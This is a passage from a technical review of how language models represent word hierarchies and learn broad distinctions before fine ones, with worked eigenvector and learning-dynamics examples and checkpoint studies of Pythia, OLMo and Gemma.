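Output vectors exist only for single tokens, and whitening applies only to the end of the network. A name such as Lionel Messi takes several tokens, so the model has to combine them in its inner layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) studies such names in four models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The hierarchies cover locations, research topics, persons, organizations and organisms. Locations are linked by part-whole relations, such as Osaka being part of Japan, so the study covers more than is-a relations.

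For each domain and level, the researchers approximated part of the network's computation with a single matrix. The matrix maps the representation of a child, such as Osaka, in one layer to the representation of its parent in a later layer. They estimated it from the derivatives of the later layer with respect to the earlier one, averaged over examples. Reversing the matrix gave a vector for each parent, which they could compare with the representations of possible children. They tested on children from branches not used in the estimate. For locations, they fitted the matrices on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They also removed pairs that the model got wrong in multiple-choice questions, so the scores cover facts the model had already learned.

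The reading test succeeded if the parent whose vector best matched the child was the correct one. In the intervention test, the researchers subtracted one parent's vector and added another's, for example replacing "part of France" with "part of Germany" in the representation of Paris at every layer. This test succeeded if the new parent became more probable than the old one. Here are the results for two of the models on the same test pairs.

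| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B, reading | Llama 3.1 8B, intervention | Qwen3 14B, reading | Qwen3 14B, intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 70% | 65% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 53% | 12% | 58% | 12% |
| Persons | 88% | 64% | 85% | 25% |
| Organizations | 96% | 52% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 75% | 53% | 80% | 12% |

For organisms, a linear method can read the hierarchy from both models about equally well, but interventions work much better in Llama than in Qwen3 14B. Much of the hierarchy recovered from Qwen3 14B therefore seems not to drive its answers, at least in the form the method recovers. Even in Llama, intervening with the vectors often fails. The researchers could make the model treat Hank Aaron as a soccer player instead of a baseball player, but when they tried to make LeBron James a tennis player, the model still treated him as a basketball player.

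The levels can also contradict each other, so good matches at separate levels do not guarantee a consistent tree. In Llama, the vectors correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans but then placed it among the fish. They assigned the Chinese city of Leping to India at one level and to Eastern Asia at the next.

Sakata and colleagues found that about 150 to 250 dimensions worked best, out of the 3,000 to 5,000 in a representation. A matrix learned in one domain often still identified parents in another, but interventions worked much less well across domains. The researchers still argue that the domains have similar shapes. They compared the clouds of parent vectors using a method that measures features such as clusters and loops, and found an average distance of 1.88 between domains, against 4.87 between these domains and nouns from ordinary text. Some of that gap may come from the processing,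 because the parent vectors had gone through the learned matrices and an averaging step, whereas the noun vectors came straight from the network.

### From neighbouring words to a tree

These studies describe an arrangement without explaining why training produces it. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) proposes an explanation that starts from how often two words appear near each other and does not involve steering or any use of categories.

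Their theory concerns word2vec, a method from 2013 that learns one fixed vector for each word from the words around it. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg showed what its most common version aims at. Let $P_i$ be the probability of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together. The dot product of their vectors approaches $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$ minus a constant. The ratio inside the logarithm is 1 if the words meet as often as chance would predict and 3 if they meet three times as often. Nava and Wyart use a closely related quantity, which comes from a simplified form of word2vec training:

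$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

An entry of $M$ is 0 when two words occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 when they occur together three times as often, and it always lies between −2 and 2. The simplified training fits vectors so that their dot products reproduce $M$ as closely as possible.

To measure $M$, they counted nouns within 16 words of each other in the English Wikipedia of November 2023, giving closer pairs more weight. They left out words with several competing meanings, which reduced 17,566 nouns to 11,735, and arranged the rest in a tree taken from WordNet. On average, $M$ falls steadily as the number of links between two words grows. An exponential curve fits the decline well:

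$$f(d) = 1.967\, e^{-1.235\, d}.$$

The next table gives its values for an example tree in which organism divides into plant and animal, plant into flower and tree, and animal into bird and fish. The last column converts each value back into a ratio.

| Links | Example | $f(d)$ | Meetings compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.967 | about 120 times |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
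| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

The effect is small beyond the immediate parent, and it is an average over many pairs that vary a good deal. Nava and Wyart first assume that every pair has exactly the average value for its distance and ask what follows.

An eigenvector of $M$ is a list of numbers, one for each word. Multiplying the list by $M$ only rescales it, and the scaling factor is the eigenvalue. The word vectors that best reproduce $M$ use the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as coordinates, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. The arrangement of the words therefore depends on which eigenvectors have the largest eigenvalues.

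The tree's symmetry determines the form of the eigenvectors. Swapping everything under "plant" with everything under "animal" leaves every distance in the tree unchanged, so $M$ is unchanged too. The same holds for the two branches below any other word. Each eigenvector can therefore take one of two forms. It either gives the same number to all words at the same level, or gives opposite numbers to the two sides of a single branching point and zero to every other word in the tree.

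The order follows from $f$ being positive and decreasing. A matrix with only positive entries has a leading eigenvector whose numbers all have the same sign, so the largest eigenvalue belongs to an eigenvector that makes no division. For the divisions, Nava and Wyart calculate a small matrix for each branching point. The matrix for a lower branching point is the upper-left corner of the matrix for a higher one, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix can't reduce its largest eigenvalue. The leading division at the top of the tree therefore has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of any division below it.

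### The seven words worked through

The matrix for the example tree has 49 entries but only the five distinct values in the table. The finest division is the easiest to check. The list that separates flower from tree has 1 for flower, −1 for tree and 0 for every other word. Multiplying it by $M$ gives $f(0) - f(2) = 1.967 - 0.166 = 1.801$ for flower and the negative of this for tree. Every other word still gets 0, because it is equally far from flower and tree and their contributions cancel. The multiplication has therefore scaled the list by 1.801, which is its eigenvalue. The list that separates bird from fish has the same eigenvalue.

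To separate plants from animals, let plant have the number $p$ and each of its two children $q$. Animal and its children get $-p$ and $-q$, and organism gets 0. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ must then satisfy

$$1.801\,p + 1.047\,q = \lambda p, \qquad 0.524\,p + 2.105\,q = \lambda q.$$

The coefficients come from adding up $f$ over the words on each side. For example, 1.047 is $2(f(1) - f(3))$, because plant is one link from each of its own children and three links from each of animal's children. The solutions are 2.709 and 1.197, and $p$ and $q$ have the same sign for the larger one.

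For the eigenvectors that are constant on each level, let organism have $a$, plant and animal $b$, and the four remaining words $c$:

$$1.967a + 1.144b + 0.666c = \lambda a,$$
$$0.572a + 2.133b + 1.241c = \lambda b,$$
$$0.166a + 0.620b + 2.162c = \lambda c.$$

These give 3.471, 1.727 and 1.064. The seven eigenvalues add up to 13.769, which is seven times 1.967, because the eigenvalues of a matrix always add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. The leading four eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, each scaled to length 1, are as follows.

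| | Eigenvalue 3.47 | Eigenvalue 2.71 | Eigenvalue 1.80 | Eigenvalue 1.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| plant | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| animal | 0.47 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| flower | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0 |
| tree | 0.28 | 0.39 | −0.71 | 0 |
| bird | 0.28 | −0.39 | 0 | 0.71 |
| fish | 0.28 | −0.39 | 0 | −0.71 |

Word vectors limited to two dimensions would keep only the columns for 3.47 and 2.71. Plants and animals would be well separated, but bird and fish would have identical vectors. Finer distinctions appear when the vectors have more dimensions. Separately from the number of dimensions, a training process could also learn the divisions at different speeds.

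Real co-occurrence counts are noisy, and noise mixes eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close together. The plant-animal division withstands noise better than the finer divisions because its eigenvalue is 0.76 away from its nearest neighbour. The two finer divisions, flower against tree and bird against fish, have eigenvalues only 0.07 above the next one, 1.73, so a little noise could mix either of them with a pattern that separates the levels of the hierarchy. They also have equal eigenvalues, so noise can mix them with each other, and a measured eigenvector may divide both pairs at once.

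The example also reproduces part of the geometry that Park and colleagues describe. "Animal" has the same dot product, $f(1)$, with "bird" and with "fish", so the difference between bird and fish is exactly perpendicular to animal. In this account, steering from bird to fish would leave "animal" unchanged because the word "animal" appears equally often near both. If a text mentions animals more often near birds than near fish, the difference is no longer perpendicular, which could explain exceptions.

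If the parent category is represented by the vector for the single word "animal", the cosine between that vector and the step to its child "bird" is −0.60, which is far from perpendicular. The cosine becomes −0.04 if the category is represented by the average of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish". But the same averaging would give zero for any three unrelated words whose vectors have equal length, so we can't tell from this small tree whether word statistics reproduce the finding that survived the 70% test.

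### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

Nava and Wyart ran that test on the full vocabulary. They built word vectors directly from the fitted curve, without a language model, and estimated category vectors from separate 70% samples, as Park and colleagues had done. The cosines between parents and steps again clustered near zero, though with a wider spread than in Gemma, and they moved clearly away from zero when the researchers assigned parents at random. A model that contains only tree distances can therefore pass the test meant to show how a language model handles hierarchy.

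To test the coarse-to-fine order, they sampled 15-word trees with three levels of division from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each starting word. In each tree, they compared the leading $k$ eigenvectors from the theory with the leading $k$ from real word vectors. The measure of overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space and averages $k/15$ for random directions. They also repeated the comparison with shuffled labels, which break the link between words and vectors.

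Both word2vec and the output vectors of Gemma-2B matched the theory substantially better than the shuffled versions did. They also matched it better than a stricter baseline that shuffled the vectors only within each tree. Replacing the exponential curve with another decreasing function gave similar results. Only 21 starting words had enough descendants for trees of this size. For trees of seven words, 144 starting words had enough, and most of these trees still matched the theory better than the stricter baseline.

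The agreement with Gemma is more informative than the agreement with word2vec. Nava and Wyart calculated the word2vec vectors from the eigenvectors of $M$ instead of training them, and they had fitted the curve to the same $M$. The word2vec test therefore mainly checks whether individual trees follow the average decline closely enough for the pattern to hold. Gemma learned its output vectors by predicting tokens, and nothing in the theory was fitted to them.

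The theory has limits. Its exact results require symmetric trees, but real categories have unequal numbers of members. Nava and Wyart exclude ambiguous words like "bank", for which a language model has to use context to find the right branch. They also have no theory of how a transformer learns during training. When they gave Gemma-2B and Llama 3.2 1B single words without a sentence, the match in the middle layers was still above the baselines but much weaker than in the output vectors.

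### Do sufficient statistics rule out a special mechanism?

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Elsewhere they make the weaker claim that the geometry need not reflect any mechanism specific to hierarchy.

| Premise or conclusion | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often | Counts from Wikipedia, averaged over pairs |
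| Vectors that reproduce such counts divide the tree from coarse to fine | A proof for symmetric trees without noise |
| Gemma's output vectors divide it in the same way | Sampled trees compared with shuffled ones |
| Co-occurrence caused the arrangement in Gemma | The match between theory and model |
| Gemma has no mechanism specific to hierarchy | No need to assume one for the output vectors |

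The evidence for the first three rows is good, within the limits already described. The claim about cause is weaker, because next-token training can also make vectors similar in another way. Each time "robin" comes next in a text, the update moves its output vector towards the representation of the preceding text. "Owl" follows many of the same sorts of text, so its vector receives similar updates, even if robins and owls never appear in the same article. The vectors become similar because the words can replace each other, not because they appear near each other. Words that are close in WordNet probably tend to be similar in both respects, so a match with $M$ can't separate the two explanations. A direct test would train models on texts altered to change which nouns appear together but not the kinds of sentences each noun appears in. Nava and Wyart did not train any models. Under either explanation,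 the arrangement would come from the statistics of the text, without a built-in place for categories.

If word statistics produce the geometry whether or not a model has a special mechanism, then finding the geometry is not evidence for or against the mechanism. We would not need to assume a mechanism to explain the geometry, but the model could still have one.

The distances in a tree don't show which end of a link is the broader kind. If you make "animal" the root of the seven-word tree instead of "organism", every distance stays the same, and so does every entry of $M$. A model that correctly answers that an owl is a bird but that most birds are not owls must therefore have information that $M$ lacks. Text can supply this information through word order, as in "birds such as owls", but $M$ is symmetric and ignores order. In the experiments on output vectors, the researchers provided the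 direction by listing which words belong to which category.

Evidence about mechanisms has to come from the inner layers, where the model combines the tokens of a name and uses the result to predict a parent. Sakata and colleagues changed such predictions by altering inner representations, which the fixed word vectors in Nava and Wyart's theory cannot explain. Their interventions worked best within the domain that supplied the vectors and often failed in others. This counts against a single general mechanism for hierarchy, at least in a form that a single matrix can approximate, because interventions that captured such a mechanism should have worked across domains. It is still unclear whether the models have separate mechanisms for places, people and organisms.

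## Why networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones

Word statistics can explain how kinds end up arranged in a model, but not the order in which the model learns them. That order depends on how training corrects errors. Most of the theory comes from small networks trained on short lists of facts about families, plants and animals.

People sometimes use "self-correction" for the repeated weight adjustment that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). They also use it when a trained language model revises an answer while writing it, which changes no weights. The term fits weight adjustment only loosely, because the data supply the right answer and an algorithm outside the network makes the change.

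### Two family trees

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure and twelve people each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to pick out everyone who fits, here Colin's two aunts. The input had a separate unit for each of the 24 people and each of the 12 relationships, so it didn't indicate which people were alike. The signal for the person then passed through six hidden units, which are units between input and output whose values the training data do not specify.

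Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the two family trees, going through them 1,500 times. Afterwards, one of the six hidden units separated English from Italian people. Another encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate value for the middle one, and another encoded the branch of the family. Generations and branches weren't labeled in the training facts, but both help to predict the answer, since a person's aunt, for example, belongs to the generation above.

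None of the six units encoded the person's sex. According to Hinton, this is because each relationship word already fixes the sex of the answer, so knowing the starting person's sex adds nothing. He expected that a word like "spouse" would have created more pressure to encode it. Error correction thus produced distinctions that reduced error on this task, but not the real and obvious distinction between male and female, which would not have reduced it.

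Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights and tested it each time on the four facts he had held back. It got all four right the first time and three the second. Four facts make a very small test, but simple association could not have produced this result. The person in each question had appeared in training only with other answers, so association would have favoured the wrong people.

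### Plants and animals

Hinton described the trained network but did not report which distinction it learned first. David Rumelhart and Peter Todd's 1993 network for learning about plants and animals became the standard case for studying the order of learning. It had eight items (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon) and four relations ("is a", "is", "can" and "has"). Given "robin" and "can", it had to produce "grow", "move" and "fly" from 36 possible completions.

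*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) reproduces a plot of how the hidden representations of a network of this kind changed during training. All the items started close together. Animals separated from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items from one another. Researchers call this order progressive differentiation. Psychologists have long argued that infants and children learn concepts in a similar order.

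### Splitting the data into modes

To explain the order, Saxe and colleagues analysed a simpler network that they could solve exactly. It has two layers of weights, and its units are linear, so each outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. The second layer doesn't let the network compute anything a single layer couldn't, because the product of two matrices is another matrix, but it does change how the network learns.

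Their smallest example has four items and seven properties.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A singular value decomposition rewrites any such table as a sum of modes. Each mode has a pattern over the items, a corresponding pattern over the properties, and a strength $s$. Modes are closely related to the eigenvectors of word co-occurrence, but they link items to properties instead of words to words.

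We can find the strengths by counting shared properties. The canary has three properties, and it shares two with the salmon and one each with the oak and the rose. For the mode that contrasts animals with plants, we add the canary's own three properties to the two it shares with the salmon, then subtract those it shares with each plant. This gives the square of the strength, $3 + 2 - 1 - 1 = 3$, so $s$ is about 1.73. The mode that contrasts the canary with the salmon and the mode that contrasts the oak with the rose each give $3 - 2 = 1$, so their strengths are 1. The mode that reflects only how common each property is, without contrasting any items, gives $3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7$, so its strength is about 2.65.

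The broad distinction is stronger because it accounts for more of the table. If animals and plants each had $k$ properties of their own and each item had $n$, the squared strengths would be $2k + n$ for animal against plant and $n$ for canary against salmon, so the broader distinction can't be the weaker one in a tree like this.

Saxe and colleagues proved a more general version. In their model, each property starts at the top of a tree as either present or absent, with a small chance of flipping along each branch on the way down. As a result, items whose paths split lower in the tree share more properties, and the strengths of the modes decrease from the top of the tree to the bottom.

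### How a mode grows

During training, each mode starts near zero and grows until it reaches its strength in the data. Let $c$ be how strongly the first layer carries a mode and $d$ how strongly the second does. Their product, $a = cd$, is how much of the mode the network has learned, and $s - a$ is the remaining error. By the chain rule, the error reaches each layer multiplied by the weight in the other one:

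$$T\frac{dc}{dt} = d\,(s - cd), \qquad T\frac{dd}{dt} = c\,(s - cd).$$

The time constant $T$ is larger when the learning rate is smaller. If $c$ and $d$ start out equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into one:

$$T\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a).$$

With a starting size of $a_0$, the solution is

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/T}}{e^{2st/T} - 1 + s/a_0}.$$

Setting $a$ to $s/2$ gives the time at which the network has learned half of the mode:

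$$t_{1/2} = \frac{T}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right).$$

With $T = 1$ and $a_0 = 0.01$, a mode of strength 3 is half learned at time $\ln(299)/6 = 0.95$, and a mode of strength 1 at $\ln(99)/2 = 2.30$. In the table of four items, the network has half learned the mode common to all items at 1.05, the contrast between animals and plants at 1.49, and the two finest contrasts at 2.30.

For larger trees with many branches at each point, Saxe and colleagues found that the time to learn a level is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{M/\Delta}$. Here $M$ is the number of categories at that level, and $\Delta$ is how much more similar two items are when they share a category at that level than when they share one only at the level above. A level with 64 categories takes about four times as long to learn as a level with four, if $\Delta$ is the same for both.

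This result requires more than one layer of weights. With a single layer, nothing multiplies the error, and the equation becomes $T\,db/dt = s - b$, where $b$ is the amount learned. If $b$ starts at zero, every mode is half learned at $t = 0.69\,T$, whatever its strength. Trained on the same data, the single-layer network would end up making the same predictions, but it would learn broad and fine distinctions at the same time.

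### Why learning comes in bursts

The growth rate $2a(s - a)$ is low when $a$ is close to zero, because each layer's update is proportional to the error times the other layer's weight, which is still very small. The rate rises as the weights grow, peaks when the mode is half learned, and falls as the error shrinks, so $a$ follows an S-shaped curve over time.

The rise looks more sudden when the weights start smaller. With $a_0 = 0.01$, a mode of strength 1 takes 1.2 units of time to reach 10% of its final size and another 2.2 to reach 90%. With $a_0 = 0.000001$, it takes 5.8 units to reach 10%, but still only 2.2 more to reach 90%. A long period with almost no visible progress can therefore end in a fairly quick change without any change in the data or the learning rule.

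The hidden representation changes as the network learns the modes. Saxe and colleagues show that an item's coordinate for a mode is $\sqrt{a}$ times the item's value in the mode's pattern. Before the network learns to contrast the canary with the salmon, the two have nearly the same representation, so anything it learns about one applies to the other. Suppose we teach the network a new property of the canary by adjusting only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. If we do this at $t = 1.5$ until the output for the canary is 1, the outputs for the salmon and the rose are about 0.81 and 0.42. If we do it after full training, they are 0.37 and 0.14. Children's generalisations also tend to become narrower with age.

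### Temporary errors about particular animals

A network that has learned a broad distinction but not the finer one below it can make errors even when every pass through the data has given it the correct answer. The table shows how its output changes during training for "salmon flies", which should be 0, again with $T = 1$ and $a_0 = 0.01$.

| Time | Learned: common to all | Learned: animal against plant | Learned: canary against salmon | Output for "salmon flies" |
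|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 3% | 3% | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 43% | 16% | 7% | 0.11 |
| 1.75 | 98% | 71% | 25% | 0.30 |
| 2.5 | 100% | 97% | 60% | 0.19 |
| 4.0 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 0.02 |

When fully learned, the mode common to all items adds 0.25 to this output, because one item in four flies. The contrast between animals and plants adds another 0.25, bringing the total to 0.5, the share of animals that fly. The contrast between canary and salmon subtracts 0.5. Because this mode develops late, the output rises before it falls. Starting from smaller weights separates the modes further in time, and with $a_0 = 0.0001$ the output peaks at about 0.43.

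A network trained on many animals with legs would for a while predict that every animal has legs, including snakes. The total error over all items and properties does not rise during this time, because learning that animals often fly, for example, reduces the error for the canary by more than it adds for the salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare these temporary mistakes to children's claims that worms have bones, which the children can't have learned from direct experience. The single-layer network doesn't make them, because all its modes grow in proportion.

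### Strong distinctions are not always broad

According to the theory, a network learns strong modes before weak ones. So it learns broad distinctions before fine ones only if the broad ones are stronger in the data, and Saxe and colleagues describe several cases in which they are not.

Some properties, such as being male or female, don't follow the branches of the tree. If we add two properties shared by the canary and the rose, and two others shared by the salmon and the oak, the contrast between these pairs has a squared strength of 5, compared with 3 for the contrast between animals and plants, so the network would learn it first. Fine distinctions can also be learned before broad ones if related items differ sharply. When items in neighbouring categories have negative similarity, meaning they tend to have opposite properties, the modes at that level become stronger and the broader modes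 above it become weaker.

A category can also be too weak to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a category hidden among unrelated items and properties. Its $K_f$ properties occur in its $K_o$ members with probability $p$, while every other combination of item and property occurs with probability $q$. With $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties in total, whether the network finds the category depends on

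$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}.$$

If $C$ is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. For 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.1$, a category with 40 items and 40 properties has $C = 1.26$, so the network can learn it. A category with 30 of each has $C = 0.71$, so the network can't distinguish it from noise. Under this theory, the network may never learn a small group with few distinctive properties as a category, however long it trains.

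### A small transformer trained on sentences

The networks described so far produce all of an item's properties at once, whereas a language model predicts one token at a time. In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, Jones and McClelland (2025) tested whether the theory still applies. They turned the facts about Rumelhart and Todd's eight items and four relations into 92 three-word sentences, such as "robin can fly", and trained a transformer to predict the last word from the first two. The transformer had one layer, with one attention head and one feed-forward network.

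As in ordinary text, the start of a sentence often has more than one correct last word. "Robin can" has three, so the best possible prediction gives each a probability of one third. Even a perfect model would therefore have a total loss of about 103 over all 92 sentences, compared with about 330 for a model that spread the probability evenly over the 36 possible last words.

Jones and McClelland divided the loss into two parts. One part measures how much probability goes to words that don't fit the relation, such as "wings" after "can". The other measures how well the model chooses among words that do fit. Learning had two phases:

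- In the fast phase, the model relied almost entirely on the relation and learned how often each word follows it. This cut the loss from unfitting words to about 5.6 and the loss from choosing among fitting words to about 188.
- In the slow phase, the model began to use the item as well, and the remaining loss fell towards the minimum of 103.

Information about the relation reaches the output through two weight matrices, while information about the item passes through four because it has to go through the attention head. This longer path helps explain why the network learned item-specific distinctions later, as does their lower strength in the data.

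Within the slow phase, stronger modes appeared earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher final values, as in the linear theory. The model's predictions diverged first between plants and animals, then between trees and flowers, and last between pine and oak. The pine is the only plant in the data without leaves, but the model wrongly gave "leaves" a rising probability after "pine has" for a time. That probability began to fall as the mode that separates pine from oak started to grow. Jones and McClelland compare this error with that of children who attribute legs to animals that have none.

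They also compared the small model with 10 large language models trained by other developers. For each model, they measured how similar its input vectors for the eight items were to one another. The similarities in the large models had an average correlation of 0.73 with those in the small one. This suggests that 92 simple sentences capture part of the structure that large models learn from ordinary text. But eight words make only 28 pairs, and much of the correlation could come from simply separating plants from animals. The comparison also used finished models, so it can't show that the large ones learned these distinctions in the same order.

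### What changes with nonlinear units and real text

The formula for $a(t)$ is exact only for linear units, and there is no equivalent proof for the networks used in practice, so the evidence for nonlinear networks comes from simulations. The plant and animal network whose development Saxe and colleagues reproduce was nonlinear, and it separated its items in the predicted order. Jones and McClelland mention unpublished simulations in which Rumelhart and Todd's network also learned its stronger modes earlier and more steeply. These cases and the small transformer suggest that the order does not depend on linear units, though they all use nearly the same small set of plants and animals.

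The linear theory doesn't extend to Hinton's family trees, because it assumes that learning depends only on correlations between single inputs and single outputs. A linear network can add the separate effects of "Colin" and "aunt", but the right answer depends on the two in combination. Hinton noted that the pairwise correlations lack the structure needed for the held-back facts. The linear theory therefore can't predict when a unit for generation would appear, or whether it would appear before one for branch of family.

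The small transformer avoids this difficulty because its sentences are so simple. The relation narrows the choice to a set of words and the item favours some words within that set, so adding the two influences is nearly enough. Jones and McClelland found that the feed-forward network played no role. Attention stayed evenly divided between the two words, and the weights that control it hardly changed. A reduced version with fixed attention and no feed-forward network had almost the same learning curves. This version is close to the chain of matrices that the theory was built for, with normalisation steps and a softmax added. The experiment is good evidence that networks still learn broad distinctions first when they have a next-token loss and a longer chain, but much weaker evidence about transformers that have to learn where to direct attention, as they would for "The robin in the tree has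 wings".

Real text is also less tidy than a taxonomy. Even the 92 sentences contain a mode that cuts across the tree, contrasting red with yellow in three of the four pairs of related items, and it was slightly stronger than the mode separating oak from pine. The small data sets present every item about equally often, but dogs and cats appear in web text far more often than mosses and fungi. More mentions make a mode stronger, so a language model could separate dogs from cats before mosses from fungi, even though the second distinction is much broader. For text, the theory predicts that a model learns common and widely useful regularities first. These will often be broad categories, but they will also include simpler patterns, such as which word usually follows another.

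The theory also assumes that training starts from small random weights. Pretraining starts from random weights, but post-training starts from the weights that pretraining produced. Saxe and colleagues state that their solutions do not describe learning in a network with substantial prior knowledge, so the formula does not predict that human feedback would teach broad distinctions before fine ones.

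## What snapshots of real models in training show

The theory of broad-to-fine learning comes from small networks and tidy data. To test it on a language model, researchers need checkpoints saved during training, which several developers now publish. Most of the studies here use Pythia, whose training took 143,000 steps of roughly 2 million tokens each.

### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model uses at each checkpoint. They gave 15,000 passages of web text to OLMo-2 and Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights, and recorded the last layer's representation of the last token. They then calculated the principal axes of these representations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the representations vary along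 them. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along axis $i$, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

If four axes have equal shares of the variance, the effective rank is 4. If one axis has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the effective rank is 2.6, even though the representations still span four dimensions.

The next-token loss fell almost steadily during training, but the effective rank changed in three phases. It dropped quickly at the start, while the learning rate was still rising, then grew two- to threefold, and finally shrank as the variance became concentrated along the leading axes. Both model families went through these phases, and so did their intermediate layers. OLMo-2 7B seems to have begun another round of them late in training.

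Li and colleagues compared Pythia with a simple lookup model to relate the phases to what the models could do. The lookup model finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the training data and predicts the next token from what followed that run there. Pythia's probabilities increasingly agreed with the lookup model's during the expansion, and the agreement peaked towards the end of that phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose sharply at about that point, and most of the improvement came during the compression. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved in both phases. These changes coincided, but nobody altered the effective rank to see whether the abilities would change with it.

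We would expect the first two phases from a network that learns strong distinctions before weak ones. In the linear theory's example of canary, salmon, oak and rose, three contrasts separate the items. All three start at the same small size, so the effective rank is initially 3. At time 1.5, the contrast between animals and plants is well ahead of the other two, and the effective rank is 2.2. The rank recovers to 2.9 when the finer contrasts catch up. But effective rank doesn't identify the directions it counts, so the early collapse in Pythia could reflect something unrelated to categories, such as the difference between common and rare tokens. The linear theory also has no third phase, because a contrast stays at full size once the network has learned it.

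Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a model almost as simple. One matrix turns the input into a list of $d$ numbers, and a second turns the list into logits for a softmax. All three phases appeared only when some answers were much more frequent than others and $d$ was smaller than the number of possible answers. Language models meet both conditions, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the width of the residual stream. Neither condition involves a hierarchy of categories, so the phases alone are weak evidence about the order in which models learn concepts.

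### Features that gain and lose importance

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed individual features across training checkpoints. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of three models with about a billion weights each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM. Most of the crosscoders covered three checkpoints at once.

The task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90%. It learned some cases, such as irregular plurals, before harder ones in which a clause separates the subject from the verb.

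At each of the three checkpoints, the researchers estimated how much setting a latent to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the size of each effect by the sum of the latent's effect sizes over all three checkpoints, so each latent's three shares add up to 1, apart from rounding. The table shows some of the latents from Pythia.

| What activates the latent | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
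|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, as in "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Early in training, the model's choice of verb depends on particular word pieces, but later it depends more on classes of nouns with no shared spelling. Bayazit and colleagues describe this as a move from token-specific to more general concepts, and report that language-specific features similarly give way to ones shared across languages. The pattern isn't uniform, since the latent for "man" is important again at the end. The researchers named the latents by reading the texts that activated them most strongly, and looked only at the ten with the largest effects at each checkpoint.

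The latent for "-ists" already groups many words, including capitalists, pharmacists and protagonists, so it is not clearly more specific than one for plural nouns for people. Between the first and fourth rows, the basis for the grouping changes from a shared spelling to a shared grammatical role and meaning.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also used crosscoders to follow features across checkpoints. Most features began to form around one point in training, and more complex patterns appeared later. They relate this to two stages, a statistical learning phase followed by a feature learning phase. This resembles Li and colleagues' finding that Pythia first matches the frequencies of short word sequences. But complex features aren't necessarily narrow, so the result doesn't show whether models learn "animal" before "bird".

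### When word categories appear in the output vectors

In Gemma, the output vectors of related words are similar. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied when such an arrangement appears, using 32 checkpoints each from three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B. They fitted a crosscoder to the output vectors themselves instead of the representations of a text. In all three Pythia models, the vectors changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600 (0.4% to 1.1% of training, or about 1 to 3 billion tokens). This falls within the period when Pythia 1B learned subject–verb agreement. In OLMo-2-7B, change peaked at 1% to 3% of the first training stage, but the peak was not clearly larger than chance would produce.

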